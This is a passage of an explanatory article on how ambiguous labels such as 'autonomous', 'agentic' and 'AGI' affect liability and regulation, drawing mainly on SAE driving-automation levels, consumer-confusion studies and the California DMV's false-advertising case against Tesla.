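# Ambiguous AI capability labels in liability and regulation: "autonomous", "agentic" and "AGI"

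## What the labels mean and the three jobs they do in law

A capability label is a word or product name that describes what a machine or software can do. "Autonomous" and "self-driving" are familiar labels for cars; "agentic" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) are newer ones for AI software. Companies use these labels in advertisements and contracts, and legislators write them into statutory definitions. Courts encounter them after someone has crashed a car or lost money. Much of the legal record so far concerns cars, partly because carmakers have sold partially automated driving to the public for over a decade, and partly because automotive engineers have a standard vocabulary against which to check the sales language.

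Ordinary usage is much looser than that standard. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) lists "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving", "robotic" and "driverless" among the terms that people commonly use interchangeably. This is usually harmless in conversation, but it matters a good deal when one of the terms leads a driver to think that the car is monitoring the road.

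### Ambiguity and vagueness

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. To an engineer, an AI agent is a kind of software, but to a lawyer, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else (the principal), and what the agent does within that authority binds the principal. Context often settles which meaning a speaker intends. *Automated vehicles*, a 2025 consultation on marketing terms by the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), gives the example of a firm that advertises a "self-drive van for hire", which probably means that the customer must drive.

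A word is vague when it has one rough meaning but no sharp boundary. "Autonomous" is vague. A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat is clearly autonomous and a car with plain cruise control clearly isn't, but people disagree about a car that steers and brakes by itself while a human watches.

Ambiguity and vagueness need different fixes. A drafter can fix ambiguity by stating which meaning applies, which puts no one at a disadvantage. Fixing vagueness requires drawing a line somewhere along a continuous range, and companies whose products sit near the line have a strong stake in where it falls. A statute can also fix one problem without fixing the other. For example, defining "agent" as "software that acts with limited human direction" excludes human agents in the legal sense, but leaves open how limited the direction must be.

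### The SAE levels

Engineers' terms for automated cars come from SAE International, a professional association whose document J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), has new one-line descriptions of the levels. The April 2021 edition called Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation", from which a lay reader could not tell who should be watching the road. Under the new description, the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. SAE International adds that these descriptions are not the definitions, which remain in the body of the document.

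| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained automation | Human | Drive |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Human | Drive, with help |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Human | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | The whole driving task, under defined conditions | System | Take over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
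| 4 | The whole driving task, under defined conditions | System | Nothing, as far as safety goes |
| 5 | The whole driving task, wherever a human could drive | System | Nothing |

For liability, the important line is between Levels 2 and 3. Products up to Level 2 are driver assistance, and the human remains the driver. Automated driving starts at Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible.org, gives the rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving, however much the car is helping. The technical terms are less helpful, because "driving automation" covers every level from 1 upwards while "automated driving" covers only Levels 3 to 5. CCAV concedes that the difference may not be immediately apparent.

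Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must respond when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system prompts the human to take over and allows time for a response, while a Level 4 system handles the problem without human help. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 4 motorway feature that alerts the person in the driver's seat to resume driving as the exit approaches. If that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe state, such as by pulling over and stopping. Waymo's driverless taxis are a current example of Level 4, and Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026) uses them as the reference point for explaining Level 5.

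A level means little without the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a maker designed the feature for, such as road type, weather, light, geography and lane markings. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and rain is far harder to engineer, despite its lower number. SAE International therefore says that the levels do not rank products by merit or sophistication. Only Level 5 has no such domain, and even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a snowstorm that would stop a human driver.

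Two further properties of the scale cause trouble in law. First, a level applies to the feature running at a given moment, so one car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 while parking itself, and "a Level 4 car" is imprecise. Second, and more awkwardly, makers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, and SAE International states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A driver who falls asleep at Level 3 is still, under the standard, the person who must respond to an alert. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver is at the wheel ready to intervene.

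*Driving Automation Definitions* treats a declared level, together with its operational design domain, as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. This reading is sensible, but it goes further than SAE International does, since J3016 imposes no requirements and is not a safety standard. It also leaves rule-makers with a problem, because if a legal duty begins at Level 3, the company that would bear the duty has usually chosen the level.

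### Why SAE International advises against "autonomous" and "self-driving"

The 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016 lists "autonomous" first among its deprecated terms, for several reasons. Roboticists have long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but popular usage broadened it until it meant no more than "automated". The broader usage makes it unclear whether a vehicle depends on outside data, in which case "cooperative" would be the better word. Some people use "autonomous" only for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws define it as roughly Level 3 and above. In law, the word also means self-governing, and no car is autonomous in that sense because even the most advanced system follows its algorithms and its user's commands.

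"Self-driving" is also ambiguous. Depending on what "driving" means, it can describe a car with no driver present, a car in which no user is performing the driving task, or a car in which the system performs any part of that task. On the last reading, a car using adaptive cruise control is self-driving. SAE Update (2022), the association's magazine, reported that the standard had deprecated "autonomous" since its first edition in 2014, and attributed the term's spread to casual use by people outside the field. The published abstract of the September 2026 edition uses neither "autonomous" nor "self-driving".

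Few others have followed the advice. SAE International also recommends against "automated vehicle", reasoning that the driving is automated rather than the vehicle, and prefers phrases such as "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Advertisers are unlikely to use such phrases, and the UK Parliament named its 2024 statute the Automated Vehicles Act. In 2021, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute kept "autonomous" as one of three modes it defined for the public (assisted, automated and autonomous), using it to mean that the driver never needs to intervene.

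Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, attribute the difficulty to J3016's wider readership. Specialists wrote it for other specialists, but journalists, car buyers and policymakers now use it too, and only the two ends of the scale are clear to them. The evidence is thin, a three-hour workshop with seven experts supplemented by a reading of manuals and media coverage, but it fits with the earlier consumer research they review. One of their examples also supports the point, perhaps unintentionally. They class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, whereas the 2021 standard places it outside the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. If specialists writing about the taxonomy can depart from it on such a common feature, car buyers are unlikely to apply it correctly.

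The safety specialist Phil Koopman says in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers have a strong incentive to blur the difference between a Level 2 feature, which needs supervision, and a driverless Level 4 system. The danger is that drivers stop supervising the Level 2 feature.

### "AI agent" and "AGI"

Software has no universally cited equivalent of J3016. In engineering, an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, with limited human direction. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) draws a definition along these lines from six developers' documentation and compares it with eleven regulatory and policy frameworks. The paper finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of "agentic AI"; existing laws mostly cover such systems under broader terms such as "AI system".

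Osmond and Jego also deny that an agent's autonomy is a matter of degree. In their view, a program either answers once and stops, or runs in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. If they are right, "agentic" is more precise than "autonomous", because we can check whether a program runs in a loop. But "agentic" is still vague, because a program that seeks approval before every purchase and one that never does can both run in loops, and the definition they propose still relies on "minimal human intervention".

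AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. The best-known definition, from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every term in it is vague. "Most" could be measured by occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and it is unclear whether physical labour counts. The definition also relies on "autonomous", another vague label. Such vagueness is acceptable in a statement of a company's aims, but it is a defect in a contract that makes money or rights depend on whether AGI exists.

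### Informing buyers, allocating blame, triggering rules

A label's first job is to inform buyers. A car buyer most needs to know whether a human must watch the road, and an imprecise label is adequate if it does not mislead the buyer about that.

The second job of a label is to help allocate blame after an accident. If the feature was driver assistance, blame usually falls first on the human, who was still the driver. Yet in a 2018 survey of 1,567 car owners in seven countries, which CCAV cites, only 51% believed that they would be liable for a crash while using an assisted-driving system. If the feature's name suggested that the human was not the driver, the human can point to that name and may be able to shift part of the blame to the maker. A court will also want to know which feature was running, what the driver had read and been told, and whether the car gave a warning in time.

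The third job is to trigger a rule. When a state legislature requires a permit or insurance for an "autonomous vehicle", its definition of the term determines who must comply. This job requires the most precision, because a company must be able to tell whether the rule applies to it before it sells anything.

A renaming at the Chinese company Xiaomi shows how a word can do one of these jobs and fail at another. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 in an assisted-driving mode called "Navigation on Autopilot" was in a collision that killed three students. China's industry ministry issued guidance the next month against advertising driver assistance with phrases such as "autonomous driving", and Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro". As information for a buyer the new name is a clear improvement. "Pilot" leaves open whether the pilot is the car or the person in it, while "assisted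 driving" implies a human driver with help. As the trigger for a rule, the new name would be nearly useless. It fits Level 1 as well as Level 2, "Pro" marks a grade of product and no technical property, and the name gives no operational design domain. Xiaomi could also change it again without touching the software. (The dispute over Tesla's names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", raises the same questions on a larger scale.)

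### The legal tests behind the disputes

Most disputes over labels depend on a few legal ideas, described here as they apply in American law. Suppose a carmaker sells a Level 2 feature called "SelfCruise". A buyer turns it on and looks down at a phone, and the car hits a stopped lorry.

If the buyer complains about the name itself, a court would commonly apply the reasonable-consumer test and ask whether the advertising was likely to mislead an ordinary, sensible buyer. What the carmaker meant by "SelfCruise" does not matter, and neither does the confusion of an unusually gullible customer. The buyer does not have to show that there was a crash, since the harm may be that people paid more for the car than they would have if they had understood the feature.

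The carmaker will probably argue that its label was puffery, which is sales talk too vague or boastful for anyone to treat as a statement of fact. The law tolerates puffery such as "the future of driving", but a court can find "drives itself on motorways" false because it is a factual claim. A name such as "SelfCruise" falls somewhere between the two. Sellers have a reason to prefer vaguer labels because they make it easier to argue that no factual claim was made.

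A buyer who sues for fraud or misrepresentation must usually also prove reliance, meaning that he or she believed the statement and acted on it, by buying the car or by looking away from the road. This will be hard for someone who never saw the advertisement or who clicked through a screen stating that the driver must stay attentive. A regulator that brings a false-advertising case generally does not need to prove that any particular customer relied on the words.

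Product liability differs because it concerns injuries, and the injured person may be the lorry driver, who has never heard of SelfCruise. In a design defect claim, the claimant argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, even if the factory built it perfectly. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, such as a camera system that slows the car when the driver looks away from the road. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. The name matters more under this second test because it helps form that expectation.

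Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker did not adequately tell users of a danger. The carmaker will point to the owner's manual in its defence, and SAE International lists the manual as one of the places where it expects makers to explain what a feature can and cannot do. Whether the manual is enough depends partly on whether people read it. An advanced driving instructor who took part in British government research thought that drivers rarely engage fully with manuals. This is one person's view, but a jury may well share it. The manual's warning also has to compete with the feature's name, which the driver sees on the screen every day.

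## How a product name changes what users believe and do

Researchers have studied how much a feature's name affects its users by surveying what people believe about automated cars and by comparing the answers of people given different names for a feature.

### Surveys of what people think they can buy

In the seven-country survey of car owners mentioned earlier, run online in October 2018, 71% wrongly believed that they could already buy a car that drives itself, according to CCAV. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, commissioned the survey with Global NCAP and Thatcham Research, the British insurers' research centre, according to Euro NCAP's *#TestingAutomation*. Among the British owners, 18% thought that a car advertised as steering, braking and accelerating automatically would let them sit back and leave the driving to it. Across all seven countries, 34% said they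 would be tempted to text while using assisted driving, and 11% to take a short nap.

Thatcham repeated the survey in 2022 with 2,000 British car owners, and 52% wrongly believed they could already buy a fully autonomous car, compared with 53% of British owners in 2018. Thatcham Research's *Confused UK drivers believe they can buy a fully Autonomous car today* gives a US figure of 72%.

These numbers depend a lot on wording. The 2022 survey defined a car that can "drive itself" as one that drives completely autonomously, as safely as a competent human, and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. An American thinking of Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free Level 2 system, might have said yes because of the hands-off part. The UK transport department's 2023 survey of 4,027 people asked instead whether a vehicle could legally drive itself. Half were unsure, 26% thought it could and 24%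 thought it could not.

*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports a newer survey, conducted for the same department in March 2025, of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75. Only 25% believed that they could buy a car that drives itself and needs no attention for at least part of a journey, and another 22% did not know. This figure is not comparable with the one from 2022, because the 2025 sample included people who own no car and the question was about attention rather than hands. The two surveys therefore don't establish whether the British public has learned something since 2022.

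None of these surveys can show that product names caused the confusion, because respondents could have picked up the idea from news about driverless taxis, from films or from a neighbour with a Tesla. The 2018, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which CCAV cites in support of Britain's law on marketing terms, do establish that many drivers are confused. *What's In A Name?* (2018), from the American motoring association AAA, comes closer to measuring the effect of names. It reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like "Autopilot", "ProPILOT" or "Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves. But AAA gives no figure for people who heard a plainer name, so we cannot tell how much of the 40% is due to the names.

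### Comparing one name with another

To show that a product name changes what people believe, researchers need to compare groups that differ only in the name they hear. Assigning the names at random makes the groups alike on average in age, driving experience and enthusiasm for technology, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested what drivers infer from the name of a Level 2 driving system alone. The telephone survey of 2,005 drivers was conducted in 2018 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Each driver answered questions about two of five names, chosen at random, without hearing the car brand or a description of the system. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought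 it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). The corresponding figures for taking a nap were 6% and 3%. Drivers gave the most permissive answers for "Autopilot" on every behaviour in the survey, and their answers varied less among the other four names.

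The answers also didn't match how the products worked. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not check for hands on the wheel, because it used a camera to follow the driver's gaze. If respondents had relied on knowledge of the products, Super Cruise should have come first on that question.

Many respondents in Teoh's survey had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so their answers reflected both the name and its reputation. This matters little for judging Tesla's use of the word, since buyers also encounter the two together, but another company's "Autopilot" might have a smaller effect. Few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so the results describe prospective users better than owners. The survey also recorded only what people said was safe.

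In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) report an on-road experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had used a Level 2 system. All of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its badges covered. The researchers randomly assigned each driver to learn the system as "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist", through a printed guide, a video or a demonstration.

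Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but they differed in much more than the name. The DriveAssist guide showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive guide showed one smiling with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until the section on limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat tone.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But AutonoDrive participants were significantly more confident than the other group on seven of 18 questions about whether the system would control speed and lane position, and on all eight questions about whether it would avoid a collision. Some of that confidence was misplaced, such as the expectation that the car would slow down for a tollbooth. AutonoDrive participants were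 also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

Singer and Jenness assigned people at random, so the difference between the groups is causal. But the cause is the combination of name, pictures and tone, and they say they cannot determine how much the name contributed. Of the AutonoDrive participants, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% for DriveAssist, yet the AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated the system. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence even people who recognise it as misleading. However, the participants who found the name misleading and those who overestimated the system may have been mostly different people.

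Moss and colleagues compared newer names, including Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Everyone in their survey rated every name, so there were no separate randomised groups to compare. All the systems in the table are driver-assistance systems, and Moss and colleagues counted only "full attention" as correct.

| Name | Full attention needed | Some attention needed | No attention needed | Don't know |
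|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 33% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 36% | 39% | 4% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 35% | 35% | 7% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 34% | 25% | 5% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 27% | 23% | 4% | 47% |

"Full Self-Driving" and "Autopilot" drew more wrong answers than the two "Cruise" names, but the share of correct answers was almost the same for "Full Self-Driving" as for "SuperCruise". Fewer people were wrong about "SuperCruise" because more of them did not know the answer. Not knowing is probably safer than being wrong, since an unsure driver has a reason to find out, but the results suggest that removing a misleading name will not by itself inform drivers.

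Moss and colleagues conclude that "(Supervised)" does not necessarily make things clearer, because 44% of respondents answered wrongly with or without it. However, their figures suggest that the word helped somewhat. The share who thought that no attention was needed fell from 12% to 4%, and the share who thought the driver could take their hands off the wheel fell from 32% to 22%. Part of the remaining error may come from the questionnaire, because the "some attention" answer described a person who must be ready to take over in some situations, which is close to what a Level 2 driver does. But the attention question always listed "(Supervised)" directly after the unqualified name, which may have made respondents notice the extra word.

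Technical names can also lead users to underestimate how much a system does. "Automated Lane Keeping System" is the generic term for a feature that drives the car by itself on motorways, but 42% of respondents thought it needed the driver's full attention. When asked what the feature does, 35% chose gentle steering assistance and only 23% answered correctly.

All of these names belong to car features. "AI agent" or "autonomous assistant" could plausibly raise expectations of software in a similar way, but that is an extrapolation. A driver can see the road while the system works, whereas a person who delegates a task to software may see only the result.

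### Manuals, screens and experience

Accurate information may not correct the first impression a product name gives, though a carmaker can argue that the manual, the dashboard and time at the wheel will do so. Manuals are often accurate. Euro NCAP found Tesla's user manual more accurate than its promotional videos, some of which suggested that the car was autonomous. But IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the manual's instruction to keep hands on the wheel "clearly hasn't reached everybody". In research cited by CCAV, British drivers understood the Highway Code's passages on automation when they read them closely, but said they don't usually consult the Code in daily life. In the Singer and Jenness experiment, the difference between the groups appeared even though every participant received accurate information.

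Dashboard displays can also confuse drivers. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said what its driver-assistance features were doing. Half had received a short introduction to the icons. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was beyond the system's range. The introduction helped people notice that lane centring had switched off, but they often could not explain why.

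Monitoring drivers and giving alerts that demand a response can limit inattention whatever the driver believes about the car, so it is likely to be a better safeguard than a paragraph in the manual. If a Super Cruise driver looks away for several seconds, a light on the steering wheel flashes. The system then sounds or vibrates an alert and hands back control. If the driver still does not steer, the car stops and calls for help. Singer and Jenness gave both groups the same alerts, so their experiment cannot show how far alerts offset a misleading introduction.

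Evidence is mixed on whether experience corrects users' beliefs about a system. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read an accurate, incomplete or false description of adaptive cruise control and then made three simulator drives over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate. Those who had read the overstated description ended with the least trust in the system, which gives carmakers a commercial reason to avoid overselling. But in a later study, 15 drivers who used adaptive cruise control on real roads over two months tended to forget the limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

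Participants in Singer and Jenness's study drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups differed on all eight collision questions, and afterwards on only three. The DriveAssist group had become more confident on five questions, while the AutonoDrive group had not become significantly less confident on any, so the drive does not seem to have corrected a false impression. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow for a tight curve when its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. An uneventful drive gives people little chance to discover what a system cannot do, and they may take its smooth performance as evidence of wider ability.

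Surveys of more experienced drivers fit this explanation. In Moss and colleagues' survey, 50% of people who had driven with at least one driver-assistance feature were wrong about the attention that Autopilot needs, compared with 34% of those who had not. In a survey by the market-research company J.D. Power, reported in Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021), 37% of drivers understood what an autonomous car can do, compared with 32% of Tesla owners. These are correlations, and people who are optimistic about the technology may be more likely to buy it. Moss and colleagues also counted features as modest as a lane departure warning, so many of their experienced drivers may never have used a Level 2 system. Still, the figures do not support the idea that ownership corrects misunderstanding.

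### From belief to behaviour and crashes

There is less evidence on behaviour than on belief. In the sampled parts of Singer and Jenness's drive, AutonoDrive participants kept their hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist, and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so these differences are signs of confidence rather than misuse. Both groups used the system for about the same share of the route and drove at similar speeds.

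The study tested safety more directly when the system handed back control without notice at the end of its mapped area. Among AutonoDrive participants, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist participants. But Singer and Jenness had set four seconds as the limit for an appropriate response, and the difference at that limit was not statistically significant. The test was also weak because it had only 76 usable cases and the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take over.

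A 2018 German simulator study by Körber and colleagues, summarised by Singer and Jenness, found larger effects. It gave people using a Level 3 system introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust. The high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, responded more slowly to a critical handover and crashed more often. This supports the view that introductory information affects behaviour, but the study did not test product names.

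The evidence linking product names to real-world crashes is circumstantial. IIHS describes a fatal collision in Florida in March 2019, in which a Tesla went under a tractor-trailer with Autopilot engaged and no hands detected on the wheel. After an earlier fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board cited over-reliance on Autopilot as a factor, and one of its members, Christopher Hart, worried that drivers might conclude from the name that they didn't need to pay attention. Such cases show that people over-rely on the system, but not that the name is the reason, because a driver might become just as inattentive with an identical system called "Driving Assistant".

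None of the studies described here compared real crash rates under different names. Comparing brands would not show whether the name affects crashes, because their software, customers and typical roads differ too. This lack of evidence matters less in an advertising case, where a misleading impression may be enough, than in an injury case, where the claimant has to connect the name to the crash. In a single lawsuit, the driver can testify about what he believed, as the driver did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case over a fatal Autopilot crash.

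## Driver-assistance names before regulators and advertising courts

Everyone who brings an advertising case must prove that the wording was misleading, but only some claimants must also prove who read it. This difference explains much of Tesla's recent record in court. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the company lost to a California regulator but won against a group of investors and, on a procedural point, against its customers.

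### The California DMV's charges

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state and can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. Its *Accusation* (2022), which set out the case against Tesla's dealer licence, objected to four pieces of wording, mainly on Tesla's website. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The third described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth was a longer passage describing a journey in which the owner gets in and names a destination, or says nothing and lets the car check the calendar, then gets out at the entrance while the car parks itself.

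The DMV relied on general advertising rules. California's Vehicle Code forbids untrue or misleading statements in car advertisements, a state regulation requires advertised statements to rest on facts, and the Civil Code forbids sellers from claiming characteristics that a product lacks. The DMV therefore didn't need to place Tesla's software at a particular SAE level. It argued that the names and descriptions presented the cars as autonomous vehicles, and that no Tesla with these features could operate as one.

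In June 2022, Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV replied that the disclaimer contradicted the features' names, and that contradicting a misleading claim does not cure it. This argument depends on the difference between qualifying a claim and reversing it. A note excluding heavy snow would qualify the claim "Drives itself on motorways", whereas a note that the driver must supervise contradicts the name "Full Self-Driving".

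Tesla's early defence was that the DMV had known about the names for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes a filing in which the company said the agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", and it also claimed free-speech protection under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. According to InsideEVs, Tesla pointed out that the DMV had investigated the Autopilot branding in 2014 without taking action, and that the agency's draft rules on autonomous vehicles had not prohibited the term "self-driving".

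This defence has some force, because a company that hears nothing more after an investigation has reason to keep investing in its brand, and a regulator that objects years later is asking it to write off that investment. But an agency may stay silent for many reasons, such as a shortage of staff, so its silence is poor evidence that a name does not mislead buyers. Silence about two names could also hardly count as approval of the "no action required" sentence. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024 but did not decide whether the advertising was misleading.

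### An ambiguous name and a false one

An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, held a hearing from 21 to 25 July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on 20 November. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). (The same release dates the accusations to November 2023. The case caption given in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* refers to a "First Amended Accusation", so the DMV was probably counting from an amended version.)

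The judge found both names misleading, but for different reasons. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly hostile to Tesla, quotes the main passages of the ruling. Tesla had long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the aircraft system, which does much of the flying while a pilot remains in charge. The judge accepted that the name was not "unambiguously false", but she placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity deliberately to mislead customers while still being able to deny having meant anything untrue. She found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

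The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. This resembles a puffery defence, which also assumes that words nobody believes cannot deceive anybody. The argument is hard to make about the name of an optional extra that cost thousands of dollars. Survey evidence is also against it, since some of the people Moss and colleagues questioned did take the name literally. Tesla's own poll gave it little support, finding that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

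Tesla argued that the "no action required" sentence described what it intended for the future, but the judge read it as a claim about what the product could already do. The sentence was in the present tense and appeared beside a product on sale. Tesla's reading had some basis, because engineers do say that a system "is designed to" do things it cannot yet do.

The finding on "Autopilot" probably matters more to other companies. Under the judge's reasoning, a seller cannot rely on a name's accurate meaning if a reasonable buyer could well understand it in the other, inaccurate sense. The decision comes from a state agency and does not bind courts or regulators elsewhere.

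### A penalty that Tesla avoided

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's California manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". The judge answered that she had no reason to expect Tesla to change the Autopilot name without the threat of suspension. She refused to order restitution to customers because the case had not established any measurable financial loss.

The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla's Fremont factory was unaffected, and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) and some other press reports put the period at 90 days, but the DMV's announcements give 60.

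Tesla complied, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licences. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek reports that in January Tesla also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

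Oddly, Tesla has dropped the name that the judge found ambiguous from its California marketing but still uses "Full Self-Driving", which is most of the name she found plainly false. One defence is that "(Supervised)" is part of the name, so nobody can see the claim without the correction. But the DMV argued in 2022 that a disclaimer contradicting a label does not cure it, and "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving" in much the same way. The survey by Moss and colleagues suggests that the added word removes only some of the confusion.

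### Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV

Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It sued four days before the DMV confirmed the company's compliance. Tesla wants to regain the right to use both names (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). A formal finding of false advertising is also awkward for a company defending lawsuits over crashes.

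Tesla's best argument is that its customers were warned before they paid. Its filing states that nobody could buy a car with either feature, or use the feature, "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". If that is right, the typical buyer had seen several plain warnings, and not just a name, before spending tens of thousands of dollars. That should count in Tesla's favor under the reasonable-consumer test.

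Tesla also attacks the DMV's evidence. According to GearCrushers, the company objects that the agency called no consumers and only one expert, who "was not a marketing expert or linguist", and that it offered no proof that the systems were unsafe. When the DMV announced its decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem".

In a passage of her decision quoted in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*, the judge had written that the DMV may act to prevent deceptive advertising without evidence that an advertisement has actually deceived or harmed anyone. This answers the objection about missing customer witnesses, but it does not fully answer the one about disclaimers, because even a preventive regulator has to show that the advertising as a whole is likely to mislead. The DMV can reply that advertising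 draws people to the product before they reach the checkout page, and that many people who drive a Tesla never bought one and never saw that page. The free-speech defence probably also depends on whether the advertising is misleading, since American law protects truthful commercial speech but allows the state to restrict misleading advertising.

### The buyers' class action

Thomas LoSavio and several other Tesla owners sued the company in federal court in September 2022. LoSavio had bought two software packages for a new Model S in early 2017, paying $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. In May 2024 the court dismissed the owners' warranty claims. It allowed their claims for fraud, negligence and breach of California's consumer-protection statutes to continue, but only to the extent that they rested on two statements.

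In the first, the "hardware statement", Tesla claimed on its website from October 2016 that every car leaving its factory had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told a press conference that month that the hardware was sufficient for Level 5. In 2024 he told investors that "we're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer", referring to customers who had bought Full Self-Driving with an older version of the hardware.

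The second, the "cross-country statement", was Musk's October 2016 prediction that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square without anyone touching the controls. He repeated versions of it on Twitter.

LoSavio wanted to sue on behalf of other buyers as well as himself. A federal court will certify such a class, allowing one trial for everyone, only if the questions its members share outweigh those particular to each of them. False-advertising claims often meet this requirement because the reasonable-consumer test is objective. A California court can infer that all the buyers relied on a seller's important misstatement, without testimony from each of them, but only if the same misstatement reached everyone in the class.

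Courts have accepted two ways of showing this: a product label, which every purchaser encounters, and an advertising campaign so large that almost nobody could have missed it, as with cigarettes. An earlier case against Honda over a braking system failed because the company's brochures and television commercials had not reached enough buyers.

Tesla fits neither pattern well, since it does not use traditional advertising and has no independent dealers. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin decided that this helped LoSavio. Customers bought directly from Tesla, and the Autopilot page of its website was the main, and typically the only, source of written information about the package. Although customers could order without opening that page, Lin thought it reasonable to infer that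 almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read Tesla's description of it.

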